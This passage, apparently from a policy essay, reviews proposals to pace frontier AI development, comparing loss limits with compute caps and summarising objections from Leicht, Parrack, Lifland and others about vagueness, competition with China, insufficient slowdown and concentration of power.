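The first problem matters most if all companies share one limit. Companies could set separate limits for themselves, or test all their models on the same text and measure the loss per character instead of per token. Someone would then have to keep that text out of the training data. But even a perfect measurement would not solve the second and third problems, so a loss limit seems more useful as an addition to a compute cap than as a replacement.

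### Objections to pacing

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that a particular mechanism would not produce, while opponents attack measures that few supporters want. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway and thinks they will choose a flawed method if nobody develops a better one first. The proposals for audited compute shares partly answer Leicht's complaint, because they specify what companies would have to record and publish. But Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

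Another common objection is that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a lead of a few months in research. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments, and use more AI across its economy. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for example if China pooled its chips while American companies did not, or if export controls failed.

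A cap on capabilities research fits this argument fairly well. The chips stay under American control but do other work, so the government could let companies return them to research if China came too close to catching up. Being able to reverse the cap this way would also make it easier to abandon under commercial pressure. The cap would not reassure China, which could reasonably see a large stock of chips serving American customers as reserve research capacity.

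People who want a longer slowdown object that such measures do too little. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. On this view, a domestic cap that gained one year would be worthwhile mainly if governments used the year to reach such an agreement.

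Exempting safety research may also concentrate power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint tend to centralise AI development, especially if they let safety research continue. Making the most advanced models safer requires working with them, and whoever has permission to do so gains an advantage over everyone else. Dean and Larsen's example would let outside customers use much more compute, which should spread some of the benefits, but it would not give them the models that a company keeps for its own researchers.
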